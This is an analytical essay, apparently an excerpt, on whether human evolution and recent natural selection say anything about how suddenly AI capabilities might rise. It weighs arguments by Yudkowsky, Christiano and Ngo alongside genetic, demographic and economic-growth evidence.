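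The formulas also apply only after a useful mutation has appeared. If brains become harder to improve because fewer mutations help, helpful mutations will appear less often, but each can still spread as quickly as before. Much of evolution does not depend on new mutations. The guppy breeders changed brain size within two generations by selecting among genetic differences the fish already had. Selection can shift many such differences together even if each has far less than a 3% effect on fitness, so steady growth in a trait does not prove that any single mutation was very valuable.

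### How much selection went into each step?

Yudkowsky puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. He acknowledges the objection that these are just three named points, and that no one has shown that the cognitive gains between them were similar. He responds that changes in throat anatomy, tools and the use of fire look to him like steady or slightly accelerating progress. This is his impression rather than a measurement, and it fits some of the archaeology poorly, since hominins made the same general kind of handaxe for more than a million years.

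A further problem is that selection on brains may have become stronger, and the fossils would not show whether it had. Suppose brains grew by 100 cubic centimetres in one million-year period and by 200 in the next. If selection was equally strong in both periods, returns on selection doubled. If it was twice as strong in the second period, returns stayed the same, and if it was four times as strong, they halved.

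Yudkowsky agrees that selection probably intensified. Brains matter much more in a contest between two hominins than in one between two scorpions, which depends more on armour. He therefore argues that brain growth could have accelerated without a rise in returns. He also mentions molecular evidence that the rate of genetic change in humans may have risen a hundredfold since farming began, though much of that change may concern digestion and skin colour.

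He denies that stronger selection could have hidden a sharp fall in returns, because mutations with very small advantages would not have spread. But stronger selection for intelligence would turn a small cognitive gain into a fitness advantage large enough for the mutation to spread. His defence works only if the fitness value of a given gain in intelligence stayed roughly constant, and he has just given good reasons to think that it rose.

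*Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* gives a different reason to doubt that elapsed time measures difficulty. It reports that the human brain became large mainly because the fast growth of the fetal brain continued into early infancy, through changes in how a few regulators controlled genes. If evolution could enlarge the brain with so few changes, the three million years it took may reflect when a larger brain was worth the extra food more than how hard it was to build.

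### Difficult for evolution and difficult for engineers

Even an accurate account of how hard it was for evolution to improve minds would not apply directly to machines. Natural selection cannot work toward a finished design, because each intermediate version has to be useful to the animal that has it. That is why freely rotating wheels are so rare in living things, despite being highly efficient. Engineers can plan a whole wheel before making any of its parts. Yudkowsky therefore expects improving minds to be easier for engineers than for evolution at every stage, although evolution has a very long head start.

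He illustrates this with an imagined history of AI. If engineers took 80 years to build a machine as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another 90 to match *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years over the first stage and less than two million over the second. Chimpanzees and humans share most of their brain structures, and he compares the second stage to icing a cake that is already baked.

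As Yudkowsky recognises, "easier at every stage" does not imply this. The early stages could be vastly easier for engineers than they were for evolution, and the later ones only slightly easier. He considers this unlikely because he sees no particular reason to expect it. But engineers do not have to follow evolution's order. Chess programs beat the best human players while lacking most of a mouse's abilities. The time evolution took between two levels of animal intelligence is therefore a poor guide to how long engineers will need between two levels of machine ability.

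Copying evolution's search would not be an easy alternative. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed about 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, since most natural selection acts on traits like immunity rather than intelligence. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the figure by five powers of ten or by 25.

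### Only planets with observers have anyone to ask

Only an intelligent species can ask how intelligence evolved, so the human case is a biased sample. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where human-level intelligence appears on most planets with life to a universe where it appears on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both, every civilisation would find that evolution had produced its ancestors.

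How serious this problem is depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Suppose a fair coin toss decides how many people will exist. Heads creates ten people and tails creates a thousand, each in a numbered room. A woman wakes up in room 7. According to the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were chosen at random from all the people who exist. Her chance of being in room 7 is then 1 in 10 after heads and 1 in 1,000 after tails, so she should think heads is 100 times as likely. Under the self-indication assumption, her existence also favours tails, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The two effects cancel, so she should consider heads and tails equally likely.

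The self-indication assumption strongly favours universes where intelligence is common, even without any fossil evidence. Shulman and Bostrom warn that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, any conclusion about how common intelligence is depends on facts that observers would not be certain to find on their own planet.

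Crows and octopuses are intelligent, which suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to flexible problem solving is not extraordinarily hard. Slides by Shulman on MIRI's website list three possibilities that this leaves open for human-level intelligence. It may also evolve easily, the step up from crows and chimpanzees may be very hard, or the ancestor that all these animals share may have happened to have a kind of brain that was unusually easy to extend.

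The timing of events provides more evidence. If many people each had one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and some of the locks took 10 or 100 hours on average, almost everyone would fail. Among the few who succeeded, the 100-hour lock would take about as long on average as the 10-hour one, because a lucky guess is about equally likely at any moment in the hour. The successful openings of the hard locks would therefore tend to be spread fairly evenly across the hour.

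The evolution of intelligence may have included several hard steps of this kind, each of which would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. If so, observers should find those steps spread across billions of years, and two of them in the six million years since the split from chimpanzees would be a remarkable coincidence. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this period probably contained at most one. Yudkowsky considers the interval from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* too short to contain any, but that conclusion depends on when the next step first became possible. If it needed only an animal about as clever as a dolphin, the step may have been possible for tens of millions of years before hominins took it.

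Observer selection therefore greatly weakens the case that intelligence is easy to evolve because humans exist. It does less to weaken the claim that hominins met no long series of obstacles, because they are unlikely to have passed many hard steps by luck in so short a time. But it still biases the record of how quickly they improved, because a hominin lineage in which larger brains stopped being worthwhile would not have produced observers. *Homo naledi*, whose brain stayed about a third the size of ours, may have been one such lineage.

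## Did evolution only recently begin to select for what humans are good at?

If selection for intelligence became much stronger late in human evolution, the speed of humans' rise to dominance tells us little about how hard minds are to improve. Paul Christiano made this argument in *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay about how quickly AI will go from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. According to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an early reply, people who expected a sudden jump in AI usually pointed to human evolution.

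Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) quotes Christiano's answer at length and calls it the changing selection pressures argument. In this argument, a chimpanzee's fitness depends very little on making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so it would be unsurprising if some simple change made chimpanzees much better at these things. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage, so if a simple change makes AI much more useful, they will probably make it early. Each version should then be somewhat more useful than the last, without a sudden jump.

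Christiano gives two reasons why selection did not favour culture sooner, even though it benefited humans so much. First, natural selection cannot favour a skill that will be useful only to an animal's distant descendants. Second, it acts mainly on individuals, and someone who passes on knowledge may get almost nothing in return, however much the group benefits.

### An example with two traits

In an imaginary species of ape, selection adds one point per generation to whichever skill matters most for fitness. For the first 900 generations, that skill is foraging. The ability to copy techniques improves only as a side effect, by 0.01 points per generation, and reaches 9 points by the end of that period. Then the climate changes, the apes come to depend on food that is hard to process, and copying becomes the skill that matters most. After another 100 generations, their copying ability reaches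 109 points.

Whichever skill was under selection improved by one point per generation throughout. Someone who measured only copying would see it improve a hundred times as fast as before, and might mistakenly conclude that the apes had crossed some threshold in how minds work. If a breeder had selected for copying from the start, the apes would have had 900 points in it by generation 900 and 1,000 by generation 1,000.

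The example assumes that copying could have improved from the start. Suppose that copying needs a good memory and steady attention, which apes develop by becoming better foragers, and that it cannot improve until foraging reaches 900 points. The history of the wild apes would look almost the same. But a breeder who selected for both skills all along would see no progress in copying for at least 900 generations, followed by a sudden rise. So we can't tell from the history of a single lineage whether the jump came from a change in selection or from a missing prerequisite. If a prerequisite was missing, AI developers could get a jump too, even if they select for the right thing throughout.

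There is some evidence that selection changed. When Herrmann and colleagues compared two-year-old children with apes, the large gap was in social tasks, especially learning by watching. This is roughly what we would expect if recent selection had favoured learning from others, but no one can say when that selection began. Nor can it explain the speed of change over the last 10,000 years, when people invented farming and industry with brains no larger than before.

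A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that John von Neumann's brain was about the same size as anyone else's, yet he was far better at the kind of thinking that produces technology. Christiano replied that his argument still applies to differences between people but is weaker there, because selection on humans came closer to favouring technical ability than selection on chimpanzees did.

### Why do chimpanzees have so little culture?

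Ngo divides the dispute into two questions. One is whether simple changes would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, which he gives a probability of 50%. He thinks chimpanzees have fairly good social skills and general skills, such as memory, but seriously lack language, imitation and teaching. No other animal has even a protolanguage, although parrots form words easily.

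One possible reason is that culture is not very useful to an animal until its other skills are close to human level. Ngo gives a 40% chance that this is the main explanation. If animals copy a technique correctly 80% of the time, it lasts for an average of five generations before one gets it wrong. At 85% it lasts for 6.7 generations, at 90% for ten and at 95% for twenty. The last five-point improvement adds six times as many generations as the first. The value of culture could therefore rise abruptly while the skills behind it improved smoothly, and the value of AI might do the same.

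A commenter objected that some techniques are much easier to copy than others. Catching a fish is easier to learn than building a house, so each technique would start to spread at a different level of copying skill, and the total number of techniques might grow smoothly. Ngo agreed this was a good point, but thought that accurate copying matters more when people must learn some skills before others.

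Ngo considers it slightly more likely, at 45%, that culture would have been useful but selection did not directly favour it. Language is no use to a speaker without a listener, the speaker may lie, and a listener who gets honest information may never return the favour. This explanation fits Christiano's argument best. But altruism faces similar obstacles, and it evolved in many animals, perhaps by starting among close relatives. If a little culture would have been even more useful than altruism, it is hard to see why it didn't evolve the same way. Ngo still finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

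He gives the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are so complex that only an animal with near-human abilities could evolve them. Human infants learn language very easily, which may have required long earlier selection for general skills. This possibility is the prerequisite version of the two-trait example, and it would make sudden progress in AI more likely.

Some commenters thought Ngo was asking the wrong question. A monkey with a mutation for slightly better teaching will not necessarily have more offspring, even if teaching would eventually allow its species to build a civilisation. One commenter compared natural selection to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra after years of physics and learns it quickly. A graph of her ability in algebra would show a jump, but she had been learning physics before then, not overlooking algebra.

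The comparison illustrates Christiano's point but also suggests a problem with it. The physicist learned algebra quickly in part because she already knew so much physics. Similarly, if human ancestors acquired culture quickly because they already had good memories and social skills, the jump did not come only from a change in what selection favoured.

Ngo also rephrased his question in a way he thought might be more intuitive. Suppose someone bred monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that had made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Would they progress much more smoothly than human ancestors did? The commenter thought they would, at least if the breeder could also reward early signs of intelligence or culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking they would not. Nobody can run this experiment, and the selection experiments on guppies and flies were far too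 short to suggest an answer.

### What could developers overlook?

Ngo's other question is whether developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much more powerful, and he puts the chance of this at only 30%. A commenter pointed out that if Christiano needs a yes to both questions and the answers are independent, his argument has only a 15% chance of holding. Ngo had nevertheless become only slightly more confident in sudden progress, because he doubted that the two questions captured the dispute. His doubt seems justified, since the commenters couldn't agree on whether a yes to the chimpanzee question would help or hurt Christiano's argument.

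AI researchers have overlooked important ideas before. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple neural networks, much of the field dismissed the approach that most AI systems now use. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it could greatly increase chimpanzees' fitness.

Christiano can reply that sudden jumps in performance are rare in the history of technology, even though fields often overlook good ideas. But Ngo thinks AI differs from most technologies because people design only its general outline. An automatic training process sets the details, which researchers do not understand well, so their intuitions about what to try next may be poor.

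The computing power used in training has also become steadily cheaper. How this affects jumps in performance depends on how ideas and computing power combine. Suppose a new idea does the work of 100 units of computing power. If developers have only 10 units, performance rises from 10 to 110, but if they have 1,000, it rises by 10%. Cheaper computing therefore makes the jump less noticeable. Now suppose the idea makes each unit ten times as productive. With 10 units, performance rises by 90, but if researchers don't find the idea until they have 1,000 units, it rises by 9,000. Ngo's best guess was that AI had moved from ideas replacing computing power towards ideas multiplying its effect.

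He also mentions a reason to expect smoother progress in AI than in evolution. An animal has to do everything it needs to survive, while an AI system can leave the parts of a job it can't do to people. A system with large gaps in its abilities can therefore be useful, and it can become more useful as developers close the gaps one at a time.

### Does generality come all at once?

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of written comments and a live discussion, Yudkowsky accepts part of the argument. He agrees that progress may look somewhat different when developers aim directly for usefulness across many fields, since neither chimpanzees nor humans evolved for that. He also considers it very plausible that the first general AI will be simpler than a chimpanzee's brain.

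But Yudkowsky thinks the human case shows what kinds of mind are possible, whatever selection favoured. Building a nuclear power plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that our hominin ancestors never needed. Human brains evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, yet they can do all of it. Natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years. Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain can bring a huge range of abilities at once, and that AI developers could come across a similar change.

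This is a good argument that such a change is possible, but a less convincing one that it would be sudden, because six million years is about 240,000 generations, and nobody knows how useful the intermediate brains were. Much of what humans can do also depends on accumulated knowledge, without which even a Stone Age genius could not have built a power plant.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* puts more weight on this accumulation. Like Hanson, it emphasises that what each generation of animals learns is lost when those animals die. If humans pulled ahead because they began to pass on their knowledge, the jump depended on a weakness of evolution that AI development does not share. Developers can keep their data, code and trained models from one generation of systems to the next.

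Yudkowsky's other complaint is that Christiano lists reasons why the human case might not apply to AI, then treats smooth progress as the default without showing why. He wants a specific estimate of how effort turns into ability, first for evolution and then for engineers. He also doubts that technologies usually have a predecessor with most of the same effect. No earlier cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and the Wright brothers' prototypes did not fly at a fifth of the speed of their first aeroplane.

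Christiano thinks jumps like these are most likely where few people have been investing. For example, a single programmer had done most of the work on Zen, a leading program for the board game Go. Progress sped up when a large laboratory, Google DeepMind, began working on Go and built AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players. He expects so much money to go into advanced AI that no one will find a large, easy improvement that everyone else has missed.

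At this point the dispute is about economics rather than evolution. Yudkowsky replies that important inventions often come from outside the areas that get most of the money. The first nuclear reactor, for example, was a tiny part of all military research. Progress will be smooth only if nobody spends a billion dollars on the key approach to AI before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it. He says this could happen, but only if the key approach is no secret and many companies already know how valuable it is.

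Christiano estimated that Nvidia was selling its AI chips at ten times what they would otherwise cost, and predicted that rivals would erode this markup. Instead, Nvidia's profit margins rose over the next few years. A large and obvious profit therefore does not always attract effective rivals quickly, though this example does not show that one laboratory could gain a similar lead in AI itself.

Christiano says his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total investment in AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thinks a jump would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then suddenly changed their minds.

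### Smooth progress can be very fast

The changing selection pressures argument is about sudden jumps, but growth can be extremely fast without them. AI Impacts quotes Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, compared with about 3% in recent decades. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, includes Christiano's graph in its textbook and points out that this scenario is not slow at all. Ngo says that both Christiano and Yudkowsky expect far faster change than any mainstream view.

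Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers when the two are contributing at about the same rate. Suppose human researchers produce 100 units of progress a year, while AI produces one unit in the first year and doubles its contribution every year after that. With no break in the trend in any single year, the annual growth in total progress rises from 1% in the second year to 14% in the sixth and 39% in the eighth, when AI passes the human contribution.

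The doubling could also speed up. Christiano gives the example of AI that makes the whole field twice as fast, then twice as fast again six months later, and again three months after that. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, any number of further doublings would take less than a year in total. The curve would remain continuous, but people would have very little time to react to its later part.

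Yudkowsky answers that feedback loops have thresholds. In a nuclear pile like Fermi's, the chain reaction dies out if k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, is 0.999, and grows without limit if k is 1.001. But the difference appears gradually. After 1,000 rounds, the first reaction has shrunk to 37% of its starting size and the second has grown 2.7-fold. Those rounds take almost no time if each is short, but they could take many years if each involves training and testing a new AI system.

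*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates how long the steep part of AI progress might last, measured from AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Even without a sudden jump in capabilities, it gives about a 15% chance that this takes less than a year and about a 60% chance that it takes less than five.

One reason is that the second kind of AI may not be much harder to build than the first. Perhaps chimpanzees could not have done 20% of human work even if selection had always favoured economic usefulness. This would weaken Christiano's claim that chimpanzees are of little use mainly because they did not evolve to be useful. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, so it would also mean that tripling brain size was enough to go from less than a fifth of the work to all of it. AI developers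 can triple the size of a model much faster than evolution enlarged the brain.

### What has AI progress looked like since 2018?

The answer depends on what we measure. The efficiency of the best available lamp of any kind has improved fairly steadily over many decades, but the efficiency of light-emitting diodes improved little for about thirty years after their introduction in the 1960s and then rose rapidly. Christiano makes a similar distinction for AI. He expects individual projects to jump all the time, for example when a team learns of a technique that makes its system work, but he doesn't expect the best systems in the field to do so.

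The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models, illustrates the difficulty. Yudkowsky sees many abilities appearing together, while Christiano says that language models improve fairly smoothly as they grow. Both can be right. Researchers have reported abilities, such as arithmetic with long numbers, that seem to be missing from small models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. Others have replied that much of the suddenness comes from how researchers score the answers.

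Suppose a problem has a ten-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half of the time, it solves about 0.1% of problems. At 80% it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. Its accuracy on single digits can improve gradually while its score rises from almost zero to 90%, and the score matters more to anyone who needs the whole answer. Smooth progress in the underlying skill therefore does not guarantee smooth progress in usefulness, which is what Christiano's argument is about.

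Coding assistants are a more direct test because people pay for them. In 2021 the two men discussed Codex, OpenAI's newly released model for writing computer programs. Yudkowsky thought the first version was surprisingly good. Christiano considered it almost useless and expected gradual improvement, with income that might start below $10 million a year and then double annually, reaching at most $160 million by 2025. By that year, several coding assistants were each earning at a rate of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Growth was faster than Christiano had guessed, but it came through a long series of releases rather than one sudden leap.

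This supports Christiano only modestly, because Yudkowsky made no clear prediction against it. He said he would not have the right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or improved massively in two. If Christiano's view gave a 90% chance of gradual improvement and Yudkowsky's gave 50%, seeing gradual improvement would multiply the odds of Christiano's view relative to Yudkowsky's by only 1.8. Yudkowsky's main claim is also about what happens after AI crosses a threshold of generality, and years of smooth progress before that point would not show that there is no threshold. Christiano objects that if a theory allows almost anything until the end, what happens earlier cannot count as evidence for it.

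Another question is whether developers really select for usefulness. Language models like GPT-3 learn by predicting text, and many of their other abilities arise as side effects. This resembles the two-trait example, because training selects for one skill while people care about others. Christiano accepts that a skill can suddenly start to matter within a single training process, but he thinks the field as a whole keeps selecting for usefulness.

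Ngo is less sure. He thinks developers may train AI on whichever difficult tasks are easiest to measure and hope the skills carry over to other work. This has partly happened. Developers now train models heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers, and they compare models on published tests. A model can do well on such a test because it saw similar questions in training, without being much better at anything else.

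Customers correct for this to some extent, since they stop paying for a system that does well on tests but badly at work. No comparable pressure acted on chimpanzees to make them good at science. But customers exert the most pressure on skills they can judge quickly. An ability that shows its value only over months, such as choosing research problems, is harder to select for, and developers might not notice how much it had improved until they relied on it.

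## Has intelligence taken humans outside natural selection?

Christiano argues that selection for the abilities that made humans powerful began late. A more radical view is that human intelligence has broken the evolutionary process. People who say this may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that natural selection no longer acts on humans, that culture now changes human life much faster than genes do, or that people pursue aims other than leaving descendants.

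### Does selection still act on people?

Medicine has largely removed childhood death as a source of differences in fitness in rich countries, where nearly all children now live to adulthood. But some people still have no children while others have five, and selection continues as long as genes explain part of that difference.

James Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, argues that selection for intelligence must nevertheless have stopped. Once language let people form groups of thousands, he says, culture rather than genes held those groups together, so natural selection could no longer act. He concludes that no species anywhere can evolve to be smarter than humans. This doesn't follow, because a trait that helps people raise more children will spread in a nation of millions just as it would in a band of fifty, whatever holds the nation together. Miles may be right, though, that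 the trait need not be intelligence.

Genetic evidence shows that selection continued long after humans had large brains and language. When a useful new mutation spreads quickly, the DNA on either side spreads with it, because the reshuffling of genes between generations has had little time to separate them. Long identical stretches of DNA around a common variant therefore suggest recent selection. The anthropologist John Hawks and his collaborators looked for such stretches in living people and concluded in *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007) that selection had sped up greatly during the last 40,000 years. If selection had always been that fast, people today would have no more than a tenth of their present genetic diversity. Mattmiller (2007), in a University of Wisconsin news release, reports Hawks's estimate that the rate over the past 5,000 years was about 100 times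 that of any other period.

In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, Hawks gives two reasons for the acceleration. Farming and migration exposed people to new foods, diseases and climates. The population also grew more than a hundredfold, so useful mutations had a hundred times as many chances to appear. Hawks admits that the 2007 estimates were rough. His team thought selection might have affected one gene in seven, but that figure could have been off by more than a factor of ten. The method could not always distinguish selection from the effects of population history, and it missed selection on variants that were already old.

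Ancient DNA avoids some of these problems because researchers can track how common a variant was over time. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and of 6,438 modern people. Migration can also make a variant more common, so the team first predicted each variant's frequency from how closely these people were related. They then tested whether knowing when each person lived improved the prediction. It clearly did at 479 places in the genome, each with a more than 99% probability of selection. A looser test gave 7,689 candidates. About half of these should be false alarms, which implies more than 3,800 real cases.

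The typical strength of selection at the 479 places was 0.86%, enough to raise a variant's frequency from 10% to about 33% in 10,000 years. Some variants changed much faster. One that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease went from almost zero to about 20% in the last 4,000 years, probably because it protected people against some infection. Another, which makes people with two copies very likely to develop tuberculosis, rose to about 9% over 6,000 years and then fell to 3%. But steady selection in one direction explains only about 2% of all the measured changes in frequency.

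Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, report far fewer cases. They tested 7,244 people from five regions of the world and found 31 signals of selection, of which 24 were in Europe and none in Africa or South Asia. The test may have missed selection in those two regions. It works worst in Africa, and even in Europe, where it works best, it would detect only about half of the variants with a selection strength of 2%. The strongest signals concern milk, alcohol and the fats in a plant-heavy diet. Selection for digesting milk in adulthood was strong in Europe until about 100 generations ago, then faded.

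So natural selection did not stop when humans became intelligent. But most of the clearest cases involve diet, skin colour and disease, and these cases provide little evidence about whether selection still favours intelligence.

### Genetic scores for schooling

No single gene has much effect on how far people go in school. *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (Okbay, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used data on three million people and found 3,952 variants associated with the amount of schooling people get. An extra copy of a typical variant is associated with about 1.4 more weeks of schooling. Researchers combine such variants into a polygenic score, which adds up the ones a person carries, giving more weight to those with larger effects.

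Akbari and colleagues calculated these scores for ancient people. Over 10,000 years, the average score for years of schooling rose by 0.63 standard deviations (one standard deviation is a typical difference between people today), and the average score for intelligence test results rose by 0.74. Most of the increase happened more than 2,000 years ago.

In the twentieth century the schooling score fell. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. Women had 2.84 children on average, and for each standard deviation in the score they had 0.084 fewer. Men had 2.73 on average, and 0.054 fewer for each standard deviation. Since a child gets half of its genes from each parent, the change per generation is:

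−0.084/(2 × 2.84) − 0.054/(2 × 2.73) ≈ −0.025 standard deviations

High scorers also have their children later, so their descendants multiply more slowly. With this delay included, the predicted decline is about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, close to what the team observed. That is roughly sixteen times as fast as the ancient rise. The comparison is approximate, because the two teams built their scores from different data and a long-term average smooths out any faster ups and downs.

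The difference in family size came entirely from early births. When the team excluded children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, the score no longer predicted how many children a woman had. The link was about as strong among women who left school after the minimum ten years, so university alone does not explain it.

Studies in other countries have found broadly similar effects. Among Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953, selection was reducing schooling by an estimated six weeks per generation. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) found that several polygenic scores in a British sample changed by about 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years of births, though emigration and differences in who volunteered could explain some of this. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection on schooling worked in opposite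 directions in men and women, and cites similar findings from the Nordic countries.

Schooling depends on health, persistence and family money as well as intelligence, so these results do not show that people were becoming more intelligent until 2,000 years ago and are now becoming less so. Kong and colleagues suspect that their score partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead and wait for rewards, which could delay parenthood regardless of intelligence. Okbay and colleagues found that their score explains 12–16% of the variation in schooling, but that about half of its link with schooling disappears once they allow for the parents' scores. Parents with high scores may, for example, give their children a better home for learning, whichever genes the children inherit.

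Scores from ancient DNA are even harder to interpret, partly because there were no schools or intelligence tests for most of the period. Akbari and colleagues point out that many of the variants that raise the schooling score also lower body fat and the risk of diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism. The score for brain volume did not change. Hawks adds that many variants in these scores are only markers near the variants with real effects, and markers that work in living people may be unreliable in a Bronze Age population.

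Akbari and colleagues partly answer this last objection. The schooling score also rises when they calculate it with effects measured in East Asia, and mistakes about European population history could not easily explain that rise. Effects measured within families give weaker support. So selection probably acted on something these variants influence, but nobody knows what.

### Culture as a faster kind of inheritance

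Intelligence test results have changed much more than the genetic scores. The genetic decline that Kong and colleagues measured is about 0.04 IQ points per decade. They estimate that it might be 0.3 points if they could count all the relevant genes, assuming the ones they missed behave like the rest. Average test results rose by 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or 3 points per decade, a pattern known as the Flynn effect. Researchers disagree about how much of this rise reflects better thinking and how much reflects familiarity with the kind of question on the tests. In either case, changes in how people lived and learned had at least ten times the estimated effect of selection.

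Culture is also a form of inheritance, but it differs from genetic inheritance in several ways. A child gets its genes once, from two parents, whereas it can learn from anyone throughout its life. Mutations arise without regard to what would be useful, while people often look for a solution to a particular problem. People can also pass on what they have learned. A blacksmith's son doesn't inherit the strength his father built up through work, but he or a stranger can start from the father's improved method of hardening steel.

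Culture can therefore spread much faster. As calculated earlier, a mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 22,000 years to spread through a population of 500,000. If each person who knows a technique teaches it to one new person a year, the number who know it doubles every year, and all 500,000 people could know it in 19 years.

However, cultural copying is much less accurate than genetic copying. When a person passes on a given letter of DNA, the chance of a new error is roughly one in 100 million, while a story can change each time someone tells it. Writing and formal teaching reduce these errors but take effort. A custom can also spread even if its followers have fewer children because of it. Monks and nuns, for example, have kept up their way of life for many centuries by recruiting new members rather than having children.

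Genetic change can keep up with human invention in species that reproduce quickly. Some bacteria divide every half hour, and penicillin-resistant strains were common in hospitals within about a decade of the drug's mass production. People can invent a new antibiotic faster than their own genes can adapt to a disease, but bacteria often adapt to the antibiotic at least as fast as people can invent it.

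### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson has tried to measure how much faster human societies grew after each major change in how people lived. He fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years and described it as three periods of roughly steady growth, which he calls growth modes. In his fit, output doubled every 224,000 years among foragers and every 909 years among farmers. For industry, the curve approaches a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of more than 11% a year, well above any rate the world economy has sustained. In less technical writing, he puts the industrial doubling time at about 15 years, which is closer to the record.

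| Way of life | Doubling time | Growth in one 29-year generation |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 0.01% |
| Farming | 909 years | 2% |
| Industry | about 15 years | nearly fourfold |

The figures for foragers are much less certain than they look. Nobody recorded output before a few centuries ago, and since most people are thought to have lived near subsistence, estimates of early output are mainly guesses about population. If 10,000 hominins lived two million years ago and four million people lived just before farming, the population doubled about every 230,000 years on average. But growth may have accelerated greatly at least once during that period. If there were only 300,000 people 70,000 years ago, in line with Klotz's estimate, later foragers doubled their numbers about every 16,000 years.

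The data for the farming era are better but still poor. Estimates of the world's population 2,000 years ago range from about 170 million to 400 million. A single curve that accelerates throughout also fits the long-run data reasonably well, so Hanson's three modes may partly reflect how he chose to divide history.

Still, growth clearly sped up. Even if Hanson's doubling time for foragers is ten times too long, their economy would have taken more than 22,000 years to double, while an industrial economy doubles in 15. Human brains did not get larger between the first farms and the first factories, so culture explains this part of the acceleration much better than genetic change does.

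### Contraception and low birth rates

For most of human history, faster growth in output meant faster growth in the number of people. A better plough or a new crop fed more children. Culture changed human life much faster than genes could, but it also increased humans' biological fitness.

That link has since weakened. Women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1960s and have a little over two today. Many rich countries could feed far more children than they have, yet their fertility rates are well below the roughly 2.1 children per woman that keeps a population stable. South Korea's rate has been below one since 2018.

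Contraception is the best evidence that people pursue aims other than fitness. Selection gave humans desires that usually led to descendants, such as wanting sex, status and the company of children, rather than a general wish to have as many descendants as possible. If people had that wish, men would compete fiercely to donate to sperm banks. Contraception lets people satisfy the desire for sex without having children, and many then spend their time and money on other things they want.

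Where many children die, parents who have fewer children may end up with more grandchildren, because they can look after each child better. But where almost all children survive anyway, better care can prevent few deaths, so a couple with one child will have fewer grandchildren than a couple with three unless that child has an unusually large family.

The usual reply is that selection still favours people who have more children. Suppose 10% of a population has three children per woman, the other 90% has 1.4, and all children follow their parents' example. After three generations, every 100 people have been replaced by only 65, but just over half of those belong to the high-fertility group. After six generations there are about 125 people and the group makes up more than 90% of them, so low birth rates would be temporary.

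The result depends on how closely children follow their parents' habits. If a third of the children from large families adopt the habits of the majority in each generation, the high-fertility group stays at 10 people and the whole population shrinks towards 27. Genes explain only a modest part of the differences in family size, so genetic selection alone would be much slower than in the first case. Cultural inheritance can be more reliable. The Amish, a religious community in North America, keep most of their children in the faith and double in number about every 20 years.

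Six generations is also more than 170 years, and in that time customs, medicine or the cost of housing could change which people have more children. Kong and colleagues say that a different social environment could change the size and direction of the selection they measured in Iceland.

The reply therefore refutes the claim that selection has stopped, but it does not show that people will come to care about fitness. Selection in Iceland favoured people who became parents young, not people who tried to have as many descendants as possible. A tendency to be less careful about contraception could spread just as well as a strong wish for a large family. Selection can change which aims are common while people's aims continue to differ from fitness.

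### A new process on top of an old one

*The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a 1995 book by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, describes a small number of events that changed how living things store information and pass it on. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, for example, and DNA took over from RNA as the main store of genetic information. Later, single cells gave rise to animals and plants, and some solitary insects evolved to live in colonies. The last transition on the list is from primate groups to human societies with language, so human culture can be compared with earlier changes in how evolution works.

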